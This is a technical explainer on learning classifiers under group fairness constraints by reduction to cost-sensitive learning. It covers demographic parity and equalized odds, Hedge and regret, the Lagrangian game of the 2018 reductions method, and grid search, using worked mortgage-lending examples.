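# Learning under group fairness constraints by reduction to cost-sensitive learning, from fixed data to repeated and adaptive decisions

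## Group constraints, weighted learning and repeated games

A group constraint limits how far the decisions of an automated rule may differ, on average, between groups of people. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules to predict who will repay, perform well or reoffend, and a rule fitted to past records can favour one group even when nobody intended it. Research on fair classification studies how to fit the most accurate rule that satisfies a group constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) gives a general method that runs an ordinary training routine many times on reweighted data, with the weights set by a game between two players. The method starts from a fixed set of past records. Later work has tried to extend it to settings where records keep arriving and where the decisions affect which records arrive.

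### A lender with two groups of applicants

A mortgage lender must accept or reject each applicant. For every past applicant, the lender has a triple (X, A, Y). X contains features such as income, payment history and loan amount. A is the applicant's group, called the "protected attribute". Y is the label, which is 1 if the applicant repaid on time and 0 if not. A classifier h turns X into a decision, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Its error is the probability that h(X) differs from Y.

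X may or may not include A. Leaving A out achieves little, because other features, such as postcode, may correlate with it and often carry the same information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) rejected this "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The constraint therefore has to apply to the decisions, and three versions of it recur in this literature.

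Demographic parity (also "statistical parity") requires the acceptance rate, P(h(X) = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. Equalized odds, which Hardt and his co-authors introduced, requires P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) to be the same for every group a at each value of y. This probability is the true positive rate when y = 1 (the share of repayers whom the lender accepts) and the false positive rate when y = 0 (the share of non-payers whom the lender accepts). The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. Equal opportunity requires equality only for y = 1, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

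*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) works through a hypothetical bank that can stand in for the lender. Its 8,000 applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 do. The groups' base rates (the share who repay) are 33% and 10%. The first three rules below come from the paper, and the fourth is the perfect classifier. Each pair gives the experienced group first.

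| Rule | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 59% |
| B | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 70% |
| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% | 81% |
| Perfect | 33% / 10% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |

Rule B satisfies equalized odds but fails parity. Rule C satisfies parity and equal opportunity but fails equalized odds, because a young non-payer is about two and a half times as likely to get a loan as an experienced one. Only rule A satisfies every criterion, and it does no better than accepting each applicant at random with probability 30%.

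Rule B's gap in acceptance rates follows from equalized odds and the groups' unequal base rates. A group with base rate p has acceptance rate p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their acceptance rates differ by (p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR). For rule B this is 0.233 × 0.4, or about 9 percentage points, which matches the table. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier is useless because it accepts repayers and non-payers at the same rate.

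Parity rules out a perfect classifier whenever labels and groups are correlated. In this example, the perfect classifier accepts a tenth of the young and a third of the other group. If the lender could foresee every repayment but still had to equalise acceptance rates, it would make the fewest errors by accepting a third of the young as well. It would then lend to about 467 people who would not repay, an error rate of nearly 6%. Equalized odds always allows a perfect classifier, because such a classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in every group.

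Parity also permits some practices that it perhaps should not. A lender may choose carefully among experienced workers and at random among the young, provided it approves the same percentage of each. Hardt and his co-authors pointed out that this can happen without malice when the lender has few records of one group to learn from. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a malicious version, in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group and then cites their failures to justify rejecting the group later. Equalized odds blocks both, because choosing carelessly within one group would make its error rates differ from the other group's.

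Parity can be checked without labels, though, which is a large practical advantage. Bargh and colleagues noted that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asks for an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to preselect people for investigation. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends parity where the labels come from a flawed or biased measurement. Equalized odds is only as reliable as the labels Y, which lenders often lack for the people they turned down. The mortgage data in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), for example, contain no repayment outcomes for denied applicants.

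In practice, a constraint allows some slack. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Rule B, at 34 to 43, narrowly fails this test. Slack is also statistically necessary. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) observed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that equal rates on a sample almost never mean equal rates in the population, and that a sample may not even allow equal rates. For example, if one group has two repayers and the other has three, the possible true positive rates are 0, ½ and 1 in the first group and 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 in the second, so the rates can be equal only at 0 or 1.

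### What earlier methods lacked

By 2018 researchers had two main ways to enforce such constraints. One was to write the constraint into the training of a particular type of model. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, did this for classifiers that draw a boundary through the space of features and accept everyone on one side, such as logistic regression and support vector machines. Acceptance rates are not convex functions of the boundary's position, so a solver can get stuck. Zafar and colleagues therefore constrained a proxy, the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the boundary, which made the problem convex and quick to solve.

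But zero covariance does not guarantee equal acceptance rates. If four applicants from one group are at distances +1, +1, +1 and −3 from the decision boundary, and four from the other are at −1, −1, −1 and +3, the average distance is zero in both groups, so the covariance is also zero. The lender still accepts 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. Agarwal and colleagues objected more generally that guarantees for methods of this family typically need strong assumptions about the data distribution, and that each method works only for its own kind of classifier.

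The other way was to leave the training routine alone and put a wrapper around it. Some wrappers change the data before training. Kamiran and Calders (2011) did this in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, and so did *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), which repairs the data so that any strong classifier can then use it. But a single repaired data set has to serve every learning algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting classifiers could still be substantially unfair.

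Other wrappers change the decisions after training. Hardt and his co-authors took an existing score and chose a separate acceptance threshold for each group, randomising where necessary, so that the error rates matched. This gives a provable guarantee, but the lender must know each applicant's group when deciding, which the law may forbid or the data may not include.

Post-processing can also lose a lot of accuracy. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, with one choice of their parameter, half of all applicants repay, group membership agrees with repayment 95% of the time, and a single feature X agrees with repayment 90% of the time. A learner trained only for accuracy will use the group and ignore X. Post-processing can then use only the group, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, with an error of 50%. A rule based on X would have satisfied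 equalized odds with an error of 10%. Hardt and colleagues had proved that post-processing loses nothing if the original score is the best possible one under squared loss. Woodworth and colleagues replied that such a score cannot in general be learned from a finite sample, and concluded that fairness has to be imposed during training.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still sorts methods by whether they act before, during or after training, and describes those that act during training as offering the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The 2018 proposal was meant to achieve that trade-off while still treating the training routine as a black box.

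### Turning penalties into weights

The black box is a cost-sensitive learner. It takes a cost C⁰ᵢ for rejecting and a cost C¹ᵢ for accepting each applicant i, and returns the classifier with the lowest total cost within some family, such as decision trees or linear rules. Theorists also call it an oracle, because they assume in their proofs that it finds the true minimum, without specifying how.

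Few software packages accept a pair of costs for each applicant, but many accept a label and a weight, which is equivalent when there are only two possible decisions. The lender incurs at least the smaller of applicant i's two costs whichever decision it makes, so that cost does not affect which classifier is best. The higher-cost decision adds |C⁰ᵢ − C¹ᵢ|. We can therefore give each applicant the weight Wᵢ = |C⁰ᵢ − C¹ᵢ| and the label 1 if C⁰ᵢ ≥ C¹ᵢ and 0 otherwise, then minimise the total weight of the misclassified applicants.

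Suppose the lender starts with plain error, where a wrong decision costs 1, a right one costs 0, and every weight is 1. The lender then subtracts 0.4 from the cost of accepting any young applicant. A young repayer now costs 1 to reject and −0.4 to accept, so the weight rises to 1.4. A young non-payer costs 0 to reject and 0.6 to accept, so the weight falls to 0.6. The learner will lean towards accepting young applicants, even though its algorithm makes no reference to groups or fairness. If the lender subtracts 1.3 instead, a young non-payer costs −0.3 to accept, so the label flips to 1, with weight 0.3.

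Weighted learning is possible even with a routine that doesn't accept weights. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008) restates a folk theorem that if the data are resampled so that each example appears with probability proportional to its weight, minimising ordinary error on the new sample minimises weighted error on the old one. *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification* (2017) accordingly treats the two-class case as well understood and places the open difficulties in problems with more than two classes.

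Woodworth and colleagues proved that learning a classifier under equalized odds is computationally hard, and exact cost minimisation can be hard as well, so training routines used in practice find approximate solutions. The equivalence lets existing software handle any set of group-specific rewards and penalties, but it does not identify the right set.

### Games and regret

The 2018 method finds the schedule through a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. The learner picks classifiers, and a constraint player decides which violations to penalise.

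A small example shows why the players need to randomize. Suppose the learner has two classifiers, one that accepts 40% of experienced and 20% of young applicants, and another that does the reverse. The constraint player names a group, and the learner's loss is that group's acceptance rate minus the other group's. The learner therefore loses 20 points if its classifier favours the named group and gains 20 otherwise. If the learner commits to either classifier, it will lose 20 points to an opponent who knows the choice. If it tosses a fair coin for each applicant to choose the classifier, its average loss is zero whatever the opponent does. This is a randomized classifier, a probability distribution over classifiers from which the lender draws one for each decision. It satisfies parity, although neither of the two classifiers does on its own.

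The constraint player can likewise guarantee at least zero by tossing a coin. Neither player can gain by deviating from these strategies, which makes the pair a saddle point. By the minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a saddle point if the players may randomise.

Players can approximate a saddle point by playing repeatedly and learning from the results. Regret measures how well a player learns. It is the player's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight. More generally, one can measure regret against any stated comparison set, called the benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than T, any excess of the player's average loss per round over that of the best fixed option shrinks to zero as T grows.

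The standard rule with this property is multiplicative weights, or Hedge. In the version in Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), each of d options starts with weight 1. In each round, the learner chooses an option with probability proportional to its weight. It then sees the cost of every option, between 0 and 1, and multiplies each option's weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its cost, where ε is a small step size. Options with a higher total cost are therefore less likely to be chosen.

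The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at d. The best option, whose total cost is C, ends with weight at least (1 − ε)^C, so the total weight is at least that large. In a round where the player's expected cost is F, the total weight shrinks to at most (1 − εF) times its previous value, so a high cumulative expected cost means the total weight has fallen far. Combining these upper and lower bounds on the total weight shows that the expected regret is at most (ln d)/ε + 2εC. Since C is at most T, a step size of √(ln d / (2T)) gives a bound of 2√2 · √(T ln d).

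No algorithm can improve on the order √(T log d), but the constant can be smaller. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) cites √((T/2) ln d). Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 83 with four options, or less than 0.01 per round, and only about 263 with a million options. This slow growth in d matters when a lender must monitor a very large number of constraints. Randomness is essential here too, because an opponent who can predict a deterministic player can make it incur the full loss in every round.

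If two players in a zero-sum game have regrets R and R′ after T rounds, their average strategies form a saddle point up to an error of (R + R′)/T. A player who always best-responds to the opponent's current strategy has no positive regret, so it is enough for the other player to run Hedge. In the method of Agarwal and colleagues, the constraint player uses a multiplicative-weights rule and the learner best-responds, with only one call to the cost-sensitive learner per response. The saddle-point guarantee applies to the average strategies, while those in single rounds may keep cycling. This is one reason the method returns a randomized classifier rather than the last one it trained.

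### Where the applicants come from

Hedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of costs, including costs that an opponent picks after watching earlier rounds. This does not imply that the fairness method works for any sequence of applicants, and the difference depends on where the data come from.

In the batch setting, the lender learns once from a fixed sample of triples drawn independently from one distribution. The rounds of the game are steps in a computation, and no applicant receives a decision until the computation ends. The constraint player reacts to the learner, but the 8,000 records do not change.

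In a second setting, the lender decides on new applicants round after round, each drawn from the same fixed distribution. Mistakes made while learning now affect real people and count towards regret. This would add little difficulty if the lender saw what each option would have cost, because Slivkins shows that following the option with the lowest average cost so far has regret of order √(T log(dT)). But a lender who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid has only partial feedback, and Hedge in its basic form cannot run on that.

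In the third setting, an adversary supplies the applicants. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the usual distinction between an oblivious adversary, which must fix the whole sequence in advance, and an adaptive adversary, which can respond to everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past coin tosses but not the current one. Hedge's regret grows more slowly than T against both.

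Against an adaptive adversary, however, low regret can mean less than it seems, because regret is measured against the best fixed option on the sequence that actually occurred, and the learner's own decisions can affect that sequence. For example, if a lender rejects young applicants for a year, the only ones who still apply may be those whom every other bank has refused. Rejecting young applicants looks like an excellent rule on that record, so the lender's regret is low, but it might have seen quite different applicants if it had accepted them from the start.

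## How the 2018 reduction works

Agarwal and colleagues designed their method for the batch setting. The lender chooses a family H of classifiers, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and wants the lowest error that H can achieve under the group constraint. The classifiers take only X as input, so unless X includes the applicant's group, the lender needs to know the group during training but not when deciding on a new applicant.

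### Constraints as linear inequalities

Agarwal and colleagues write every constraint in the form Mμ(h) ≤ c. Here μ(h) is a list of averages describing how h treats people, M is a matrix of fixed numbers, and c is a list of tolerances. Each row of M combines some of the averages into one inequality. The averages are conditional moments:

μⱼ(h) = E[gⱼ(X, A, Y, h(X)) | Eⱼ]

The function gⱼ takes values between 0 and 1 and may depend on the decision h(X). The event Eⱼ specifies the people to average over and may depend on X, A and Y, but not on h.

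For demographic parity, gⱼ is the decision, so each moment is an acceptance rate. The bank with 6,000 experienced and 2,000 young applicants needs three moments, one for each group and one for all applicants. Parity requires each group's rate to equal the overall rate, and each equality splits into two inequalities. The last column applies these inequalities to the earlier rule B, which accepts 43.3% of experienced applicants, 34% of young applicants and 41% overall.

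| Constraint | Experienced rate | Young rate | Overall rate | Value for rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced not too high | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.023 |
| Experienced not too low | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.023 |
| Young not too high | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.070 |
| Young not too low | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.070 |

The three middle columns are the matrix M. With a tolerance of 0.05 in every row, rule B breaks only the last constraint. The young group's deviation is three times the other group's because the young group is a third as large and so has less influence on the overall rate. The tolerance limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so two groups of equal size may differ by up to 0.10.

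Equalized odds works the same way with narrower events. The moments are the acceptance rates among people with A = a and Y = y, and among all people with Y = y. With two groups, this gives six moments and eight inequalities. Equal opportunity keeps only the rows with y = 1. For equal accuracy across groups, gⱼ is 1 when the decision matches the label and 0 otherwise.

A lender can also stack the rows for several criteria, although the guarantees become vacuous if the criteria contradict each other. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) does this for decisions with more than two outcomes, using a rate analogous to the acceptance rate for each combination of group and outcome. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extends the form to numerical scores. Parity for a score means that, at every threshold, the share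 of people above it is the same in each group, so the method places a grid of thresholds over the range of scores and imposes the parity constraints at each one.

Predictive parity does not fit the reduction because it conditions on an event that depends on the classifier h. It requires that accepted applicants repay at the same rate in every group, so P(Y = 1 | h(X) = 1, A = a) must be the same for every a, and h determines who is accepted. Calibration has the same problem. It requires, for example, that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay in each group, and the model determines who has that score.

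Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, point out that a rate such as the share of accepted applicants who repay is a ratio of two linear quantities. The method needs the rate for a random mix of classifiers to equal the average of their rates, which is not generally true of ratios. Suppose one classifier accepts 10 people from a group, of whom 9 repay, and another accepts 90, of whom 45 repay. Their repayment rates are 90% and 50%. If the lender tosses a coin to choose between them, it accepts 50 people on average, of whom 27 repay, so the combined rate is 54% rather than the midpoint of 70%.

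There is a partial way round this. A lender can require that at least 80% of the accepted people in each group repay, because this is the same as requiring

P(Y = 1, h(X) = 1 | A = a) − 0.8 × P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) ≥ 0

Both terms now average over the whole group. Celis and colleagues solve the harder problem through a family of problems with fixed lower and upper bounds of this kind. But Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) warn in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* that with a fixed level, missing the inequality by a small amount does not translate directly into a small shortfall in the ratio, which makes it harder to predict how the rule will do on new applicants.

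### Why the learner mixes classifiers

Finding the best single classifier under these constraints is awkward, because the lender cannot move gradually from one decision tree to another. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the learner choose a randomized classifier Q, which assigns a probability Q(h) to each member of H. Its error and its moments are weighted averages:

err(Q) = Σ Q(h) err(h)  and  μⱼ(Q) = Σ Q(h) μⱼ(h)

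The weighted average in the second equation is correct only because the rule about events keeps the people in Eⱼ the same whichever classifier the lender draws. The repayment rates above did not meet this condition. The two equations show that the error and every constraint are linear in the probabilities Q(h), so the task is a linear program. It has one variable for each classifier in H, which is usually far too many to write down, and the game is a way to solve the program without listing them all.

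As an example, suppose there are only two classifiers and two groups of equal size, and each group's acceptance rate may differ from the overall rate by at most a tolerance of 0.05. Classifier h₁ has an error of 0.10 and accepts 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Its overall rate is 50%, so each group's rate differs from it by 0.20, four times the tolerance. Classifier h₂ accepts everyone, so both groups have the same rate, but its error is 0.40.

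A lender limited to one classifier would have to use h₂. If the lender instead uses h₁ with probability q and h₂ otherwise, each group's acceptance rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2q, and the error is 0.4 − 0.3q. The error falls as q grows, so the lender sets q to 0.25, the largest value the tolerance allows, which gives an error of 0.325. The mixture accepts 92.5% of the first group and 82.5% of the second, or 87.5% overall.

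Mixing can help even if the lender may use any rule, including one that depends on the group. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a small example. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not the Alekh Agarwal of the 2018 paper.) Everyone in the first group has the same features, and three quarters of them have a positive label. The second group is the same size and splits evenly into two types, one with half positive labels and the other with none. A deterministic rule must accept all or none of the first group, so under exact parity it must do the same with the second, and its error is 1/2 either way. If the lender instead accepts each member of the first group with probability 1/2, and accepts only the type with some positive labels from the second, both acceptance rates are 1/2 and the error falls to 3/8.

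### The Lagrangian and the cap on the multipliers

To turn the linear program into a game, Agarwal and colleagues attach a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 to each constraint and define the Lagrangian, which is the amount the learner pays the constraint player:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (value of constraint k − tolerance of constraint k)

The error and the constraint values come from the lender's sample, and the tolerances include extra slack for sampling error. The learner chooses Q to make L small, and the constraint player chooses λ to make it large.

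If the multipliers had no upper limit, the constraint player could make the payment arbitrarily large whenever Q broke a constraint. If Q satisfied every constraint, the constraint player could do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, and the payment would equal Q's error. The learner's best choice would therefore be the randomized classifier that the lender wants. Agarwal and colleagues instead limit the sum of the multipliers to B, which ensures that the game has a saddle point and that an iterative algorithm can approach it.

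In the example, h₁ breaks two of the four constraints, because the first group's rate is too high and the second group's is too low. Let s be the sum of these two multipliers, and set the other two to zero. Classifier h₁ exceeds each tolerance by 0.15, and h₂ has 0.05 to spare. The payments are

L(h₁, λ) = 0.10 + 0.15s  and  L(h₂, λ) = 0.40 − 0.05s

The learner's best response is h₁ when s is below 1.5 and h₂ when it is above. At s = 1.5 both classifiers give a Lagrangian of 0.325, which is also the error of the best mixture. That mixture and s = 1.5 form the saddle point. The learner cannot lower the Lagrangian by changing its probabilities, because both classifiers give the same value. The constraint player cannot raise it by changing s, because the mixture meets both tolerances exactly and the multipliers have no effect.

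Now suppose B = 1, so s is at most 1. Then h₁ has a cost of at most 0.25 and h₂ has a cost of at least 0.35. The learner therefore always plays h₁, and the game settles on a classifier that violates the constraint by a wide margin. Moving from h₂ to h₁ lowers the error by 0.30 and raises the deviation by 0.20, a reduction in error of 1.5 per unit of added deviation, so a penalty of 1 per unit is too weak to prevent the move.

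The lender does not know the figure of 1.5 in advance but can sometimes bound it. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) shows that the constraints hold approximately only if the cap exceeds the average sum of the multipliers by enough, and that if some classifier satisfies every constraint with a margin γ, this sum is at most about the range of possible errors divided by γ. In the example, h₂ has a margin of 0.05 and the errors differ by 0.30, so the sum cannot exceed 6. Any cap well above 6 is therefore safe, but a larger cap requires more rounds.

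Cotter and colleagues argue on practical grounds against replacing the game with a fixed penalty in the training objective. The person training the model would have to find the right weight for each goal, and the weights can interact in unexpected ways, whereas a tolerance means the same thing whatever other constraints are present. In the example, no fixed penalty works. Any s below 1.5 produces h₁, and any s above it produces h₂. At exactly 1.5, the two have the same objective value, so minimizing the objective does not determine that they should be mixed in the ratio of one to three.

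### From multipliers to costs

For given multipliers λ, L is linear in Q, so L(Q, λ) is a weighted average of the values L(h, λ) for individual classifiers. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so the learner always has a best response that is a single classifier, found by minimising L(h, λ) over H. The tolerances do not depend on h and can be ignored in this minimisation. The remaining objective is the error plus a weighted sum of moments, which the lender has to divide among individual applicants.

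Each moment is an average over the people in Eⱼ. If pⱼ is the share of the sample in that event, the same moment is an average over the entire sample in which the people in Eⱼ count 1/pⱼ times and everyone else counts zero. The cost of accepting applicant i is therefore

C¹ᵢ = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} + Σ (Mₖⱼ λₖ / pⱼ) × gⱼ(Xᵢ, Aᵢ, Yᵢ, 1)

The sum runs over all constraints k and all events j that include the applicant, and 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} is 1 for a non-payer and 0 for a repayer. The cost of rejection, C⁰ᵢ, uses the same formula with the decision set to 0 instead of 1. For parity and equalized odds, gⱼ is the decision itself, so the extra terms are zero for a rejection and C⁰ᵢ is 1 for a repayer and 0 for a non-payer.

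Parity has two multipliers for each group, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Only their difference matters to the learner. If λₐ is the first minus the second, the cost becomes

C¹ᵢ = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} + λₐ/pₐ − (sum of λ over all groups)

where a is the applicant's group. Accepting someone raises the group's own acceptance rate, which gives the term λₐ/pₐ. It also raises the overall rate, against which the method measures every group, and this gives the sum that the formula subtracts.

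Suppose the bank's constraint player sets λ to −0.3 for young applicants, because their rate is too low, and to 0 for experienced ones. Young applicants make up a quarter of the sample, so accepting one costs an extra −0.3/0.25 + 0.3 = −0.9. Accepting an experienced applicant costs an extra 0.3. The lender then gives each applicant the weight |C⁰ᵢ − C¹ᵢ|, as in any cost-sensitive problem:

| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Label and weight for the learner |
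|---|---|---|---|
| Young, repays | 1 | −0.9 | accept, 1.9 |
| Young, does not repay | 0 | 0.1 | reject, 0.1 |
| Experienced, repays | 1 | 0.3 | accept, 0.7 |
| Experienced, does not repay | 0 | 1.3 | reject, 1.3 |

Accepting a young non-payer now adds little to the learner's loss. For any multipliers, the adjustments average to zero over the whole sample (here, a quarter at −0.9 and three quarters at 0.3). They therefore add no net penalty for a classifier that accepts everyone, which is correct because such a classifier satisfies parity.

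For equalized odds, the adjustment depends on the label as well:

C¹ᵢ = 1{Yᵢ ≠ 1} + λ₍ₐ,ᵧ₎/p₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ − (sum of λ₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ over all groups)/pᵧ

Here p₍ₐ,ᵧ₎ is the share of the sample with the applicant's group and label, and pᵧ is the share with that label. The adjustments can be large if few people have that combination of group and label. Only 200 of the bank's 8,000 applicants are young repayers, a share of 0.025. A multiplier of just −0.1 on their true positive rate lowers the cost of accepting each of them by about 3.6, so a few records can strongly influence the classifier.

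In the two-classifier example, each group is half the sample, so the extra cost of acceptance is 2λ₁ − λ₁ − λ₂ = λ₁ − λ₂ in the first group and the negative of this in the second. At the saddle point, these costs are +1.5 and −1.5, no matter how the constraint player divides the total of 1.5 between the two violated constraints. The average cost of h₁ is then 0.10 + 1.5 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 0.40, where 0.35 and 0.15 are the shares of the whole sample that h₁ accepts from the first and second groups. This equals the average cost of h₂, so the cost-sensitive learner is indifferent between the two, as follows from the Lagrangian.

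The same step works with more than two outcomes. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reduces the learner's problem for given multipliers to a cost-sensitive problem. Its algorithm takes a few gradient steps in each round, whereas the 2018 method assumes an exact minimum.

### The algorithm

If Q satisfies every constraint, the constraint player's best response is to set all the multipliers to zero. Otherwise, its best response is to put the entire amount B on the constraint that Q violates most.

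But the method would fail if the constraint player best-responded to each new classifier. In the example with B = 2, the learner would start with h₁, and the constraint player would set the multiplier to 2. The learner would then switch to h₂, the constraint player would drop the multiplier to zero, and the learner would return to h₁. Each classifier would appear in half of the rounds, so the average deviation would be 0.10, twice the tolerance, no matter how many rounds they played.

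The constraint player therefore needs to adjust the multipliers gradually. Agarwal and colleagues use exponentiated gradient, which in this setting is equivalent to Hedge with one option per constraint. Their Algorithm 1 takes the sample, the constraints, the cap B, a target accuracy ν and a step size η. It keeps a running score θₖ for each constraint, starting at zero, and repeats the following steps.

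1. Set the multipliers to λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where the sum covers all constraints. The 1 in the denominator represents an additional option that carries no penalty. It allows the total to fall below B, and if every score becomes very negative the multipliers approach zero.
2. Compute the two costs for each applicant and call the cost-sensitive learner, which returns the classifier hₜ.
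3. Let Q̂ₜ be the randomized classifier that draws uniformly from h₁, …, hₜ. Calculate the payment if the constraint player best-responded to Q̂ₜ. This is the most that the learner could lose with it.
4. Average the multipliers from all rounds so far, and call the cost-sensitive learner again to find the best response to this average. The resulting payment is the least that the constraint player could receive.
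5. Compare both figures with the payment when the two averages play each other. The larger of the two differences, νₜ, is the most that either player could gain by deviating. If νₜ is at most ν, stop and return the two averages. The lender uses Q̂ₜ.
6. Otherwise add η × (value of constraint k − tolerance of constraint k) to each θₖ, using the latest classifier hₜ. The score rises if hₜ broke the constraint and falls if it had room to spare.

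Each round calls the training routine twice, once to choose a classifier and once to check whether to stop. The constraint player only has to compute a few sums. The check in step 5 and the update in step 6 use the exact acceptance rates, and the algorithm never uses a smooth approximation of the constraint.

### The successive choices keep alternating

The two-classifier example, with B = 2 and η = 2, shows how the learner reaches the right mixture. In round 1, all four multipliers are 0.4. The penalties for too high and too low cancel, so acceptance has no extra cost, and the learner picks h₁ because it has the lower error. h₁ violates two constraints, so their multipliers grow. The extra cost of accepting someone from the first group is 0.61 in round 2, 1.08 in round 3 and 1.41 in round 4. These are all below 1.5, so the learner keeps choosing h₁. In round 5 the extra cost reaches 1.61,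 and the learner switches to h₂.

Classifier h₂ satisfies every constraint with slack, so the multipliers slowly start to shrink. The learner stays with h₂ until round 10, when the extra cost drops to 1.49 and the learner returns to h₁ for one round. From round 21 onwards, the learner repeatedly plays h₁ once and then h₂ three times, for as long as the algorithm runs.

The ratio of one to three follows from the update in step 6. A round with h₁ adds 0.15η to the scores of the two broken constraints, and a round with h₂ subtracts 0.05η from them. The scores stay level only if there are three rounds of h₂ for every round of h₁. This mixture also meets the tolerance exactly.

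| Rounds played | Rounds with h₁ | Share of h₁ | Average deviation from the overall rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.060 | 0.310 |
| 40 | 11 | 27.5% | 0.055 | 0.318 |
| 100 | 26 | 26% | 0.052 | 0.322 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 25.1% | 0.050 | 0.325 |

A lender who asked for an accuracy of ν = 0.01 would have stopped by round 40. Only the average over rounds approaches the optimum, because in each round the learner chooses either a classifier whose disparity is four times the tolerance or one that accepts everybody. If the lender kept only the last classifier, the stopping round would determine which of the two it got.

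This behaviour is common in zero-sum games. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, give a conversion that makes each round's strategy, like the average, close to a saddle point. The conversion would not give the lender a single classifier, because the learner's only saddle-point strategy in the example is a mixture. Cotter and colleagues make the same point about constrained training in general, with a case in which no single choice of model parameters and multipliers is a saddle point, so training cannot converge to one.

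The final mixture may contain a different classifier for every round, so the lender might have to store hundreds of models. Cotter and colleagues show that, with m constraints, some mixture of at most m + 1 of the classifiers already found is at least as good as the uniform average. The lender can find it by solving a small linear program with one variable for each classifier found so far. In the example, this gives the exact answer in round 5, as soon as h₂ appears, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Fairlearn, an open-source library that implements the 2018 method, runs a similar step after each round by default.

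### Searching for a single classifier

Even a mixture of two classifiers can be hard to use. Fairlearn picks a classifier at random each time it makes a prediction, so the same application can get different answers if it is run twice. Agarwal and Deshpande list this inconsistency among the practical limits of randomized decisions. The lender could replace the random draw with a fixed rule that assigns each applicant to one of the classifiers. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) studies such rules and reports that an earlier method for constructing them typically gave similar people very different predictions.

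Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search for lenders who prefer a deterministic classifier and will accept a somewhat higher error or a modest violation of the fairness constraints. It relies on the fact that every classifier in the best mixture is a best response to the saddle-point multipliers. If the lender knew those multipliers, one call to the cost-sensitive learner would return such a classifier. Grid search instead tries many values of the multipliers, trains one classifier for each, and lets the lender choose the classifier whose trade-off it prefers.

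The grid can be small when there are few groups. Under parity, the adjustments to the cost of acceptance average to zero over the sample. With two groups that have shares p₁ and p₂, a first adjustment of δ therefore fixes the second at −p₁δ/p₂, and the lender has to search along only one line. Equalized odds with two groups needs two dimensions, one for each label. With four groups, parity needs three dimensions and equalized odds needs six. Agarwal and colleagues considered that grid search took too much computation, and Cotter and colleagues likewise describe it as less suitable when there are many constraints.

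In the two-classifier example, every δ below 1.5 returns h₁ and every δ above 1.5 returns h₂. Only h₂ meets the tolerance, so a lender who insists on a single classifier has an error of 0.40, compared with 0.325 for the mixture. A real family contains many more classifiers, and the grid will usually find some between these two.

Grid search can still miss the best deterministic classifier. If a third classifier, h₃, has an error of 0.33 and a deviation of 0.05, it meets the tolerance and is much more accurate than h₂, so it is the best deterministic choice. For each δ, grid search picks the classifier with the lowest error plus δ times deviation, which is 0.10 + 0.2δ for h₁, 0.40 for h₂ and 0.33 + 0.05δ for h₃. This sum is lower for h₁ than for h₃ when δ is at most 1.5, and lower for h₂ than for h₃ when δ is at least 1.5, so grid search never returns h₃, however fine the grid. A mixture of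 h₁ and h₂ has the same deviation as h₃ and a slightly lower error, and grid search can find only classifiers that no mixture beats in this way.

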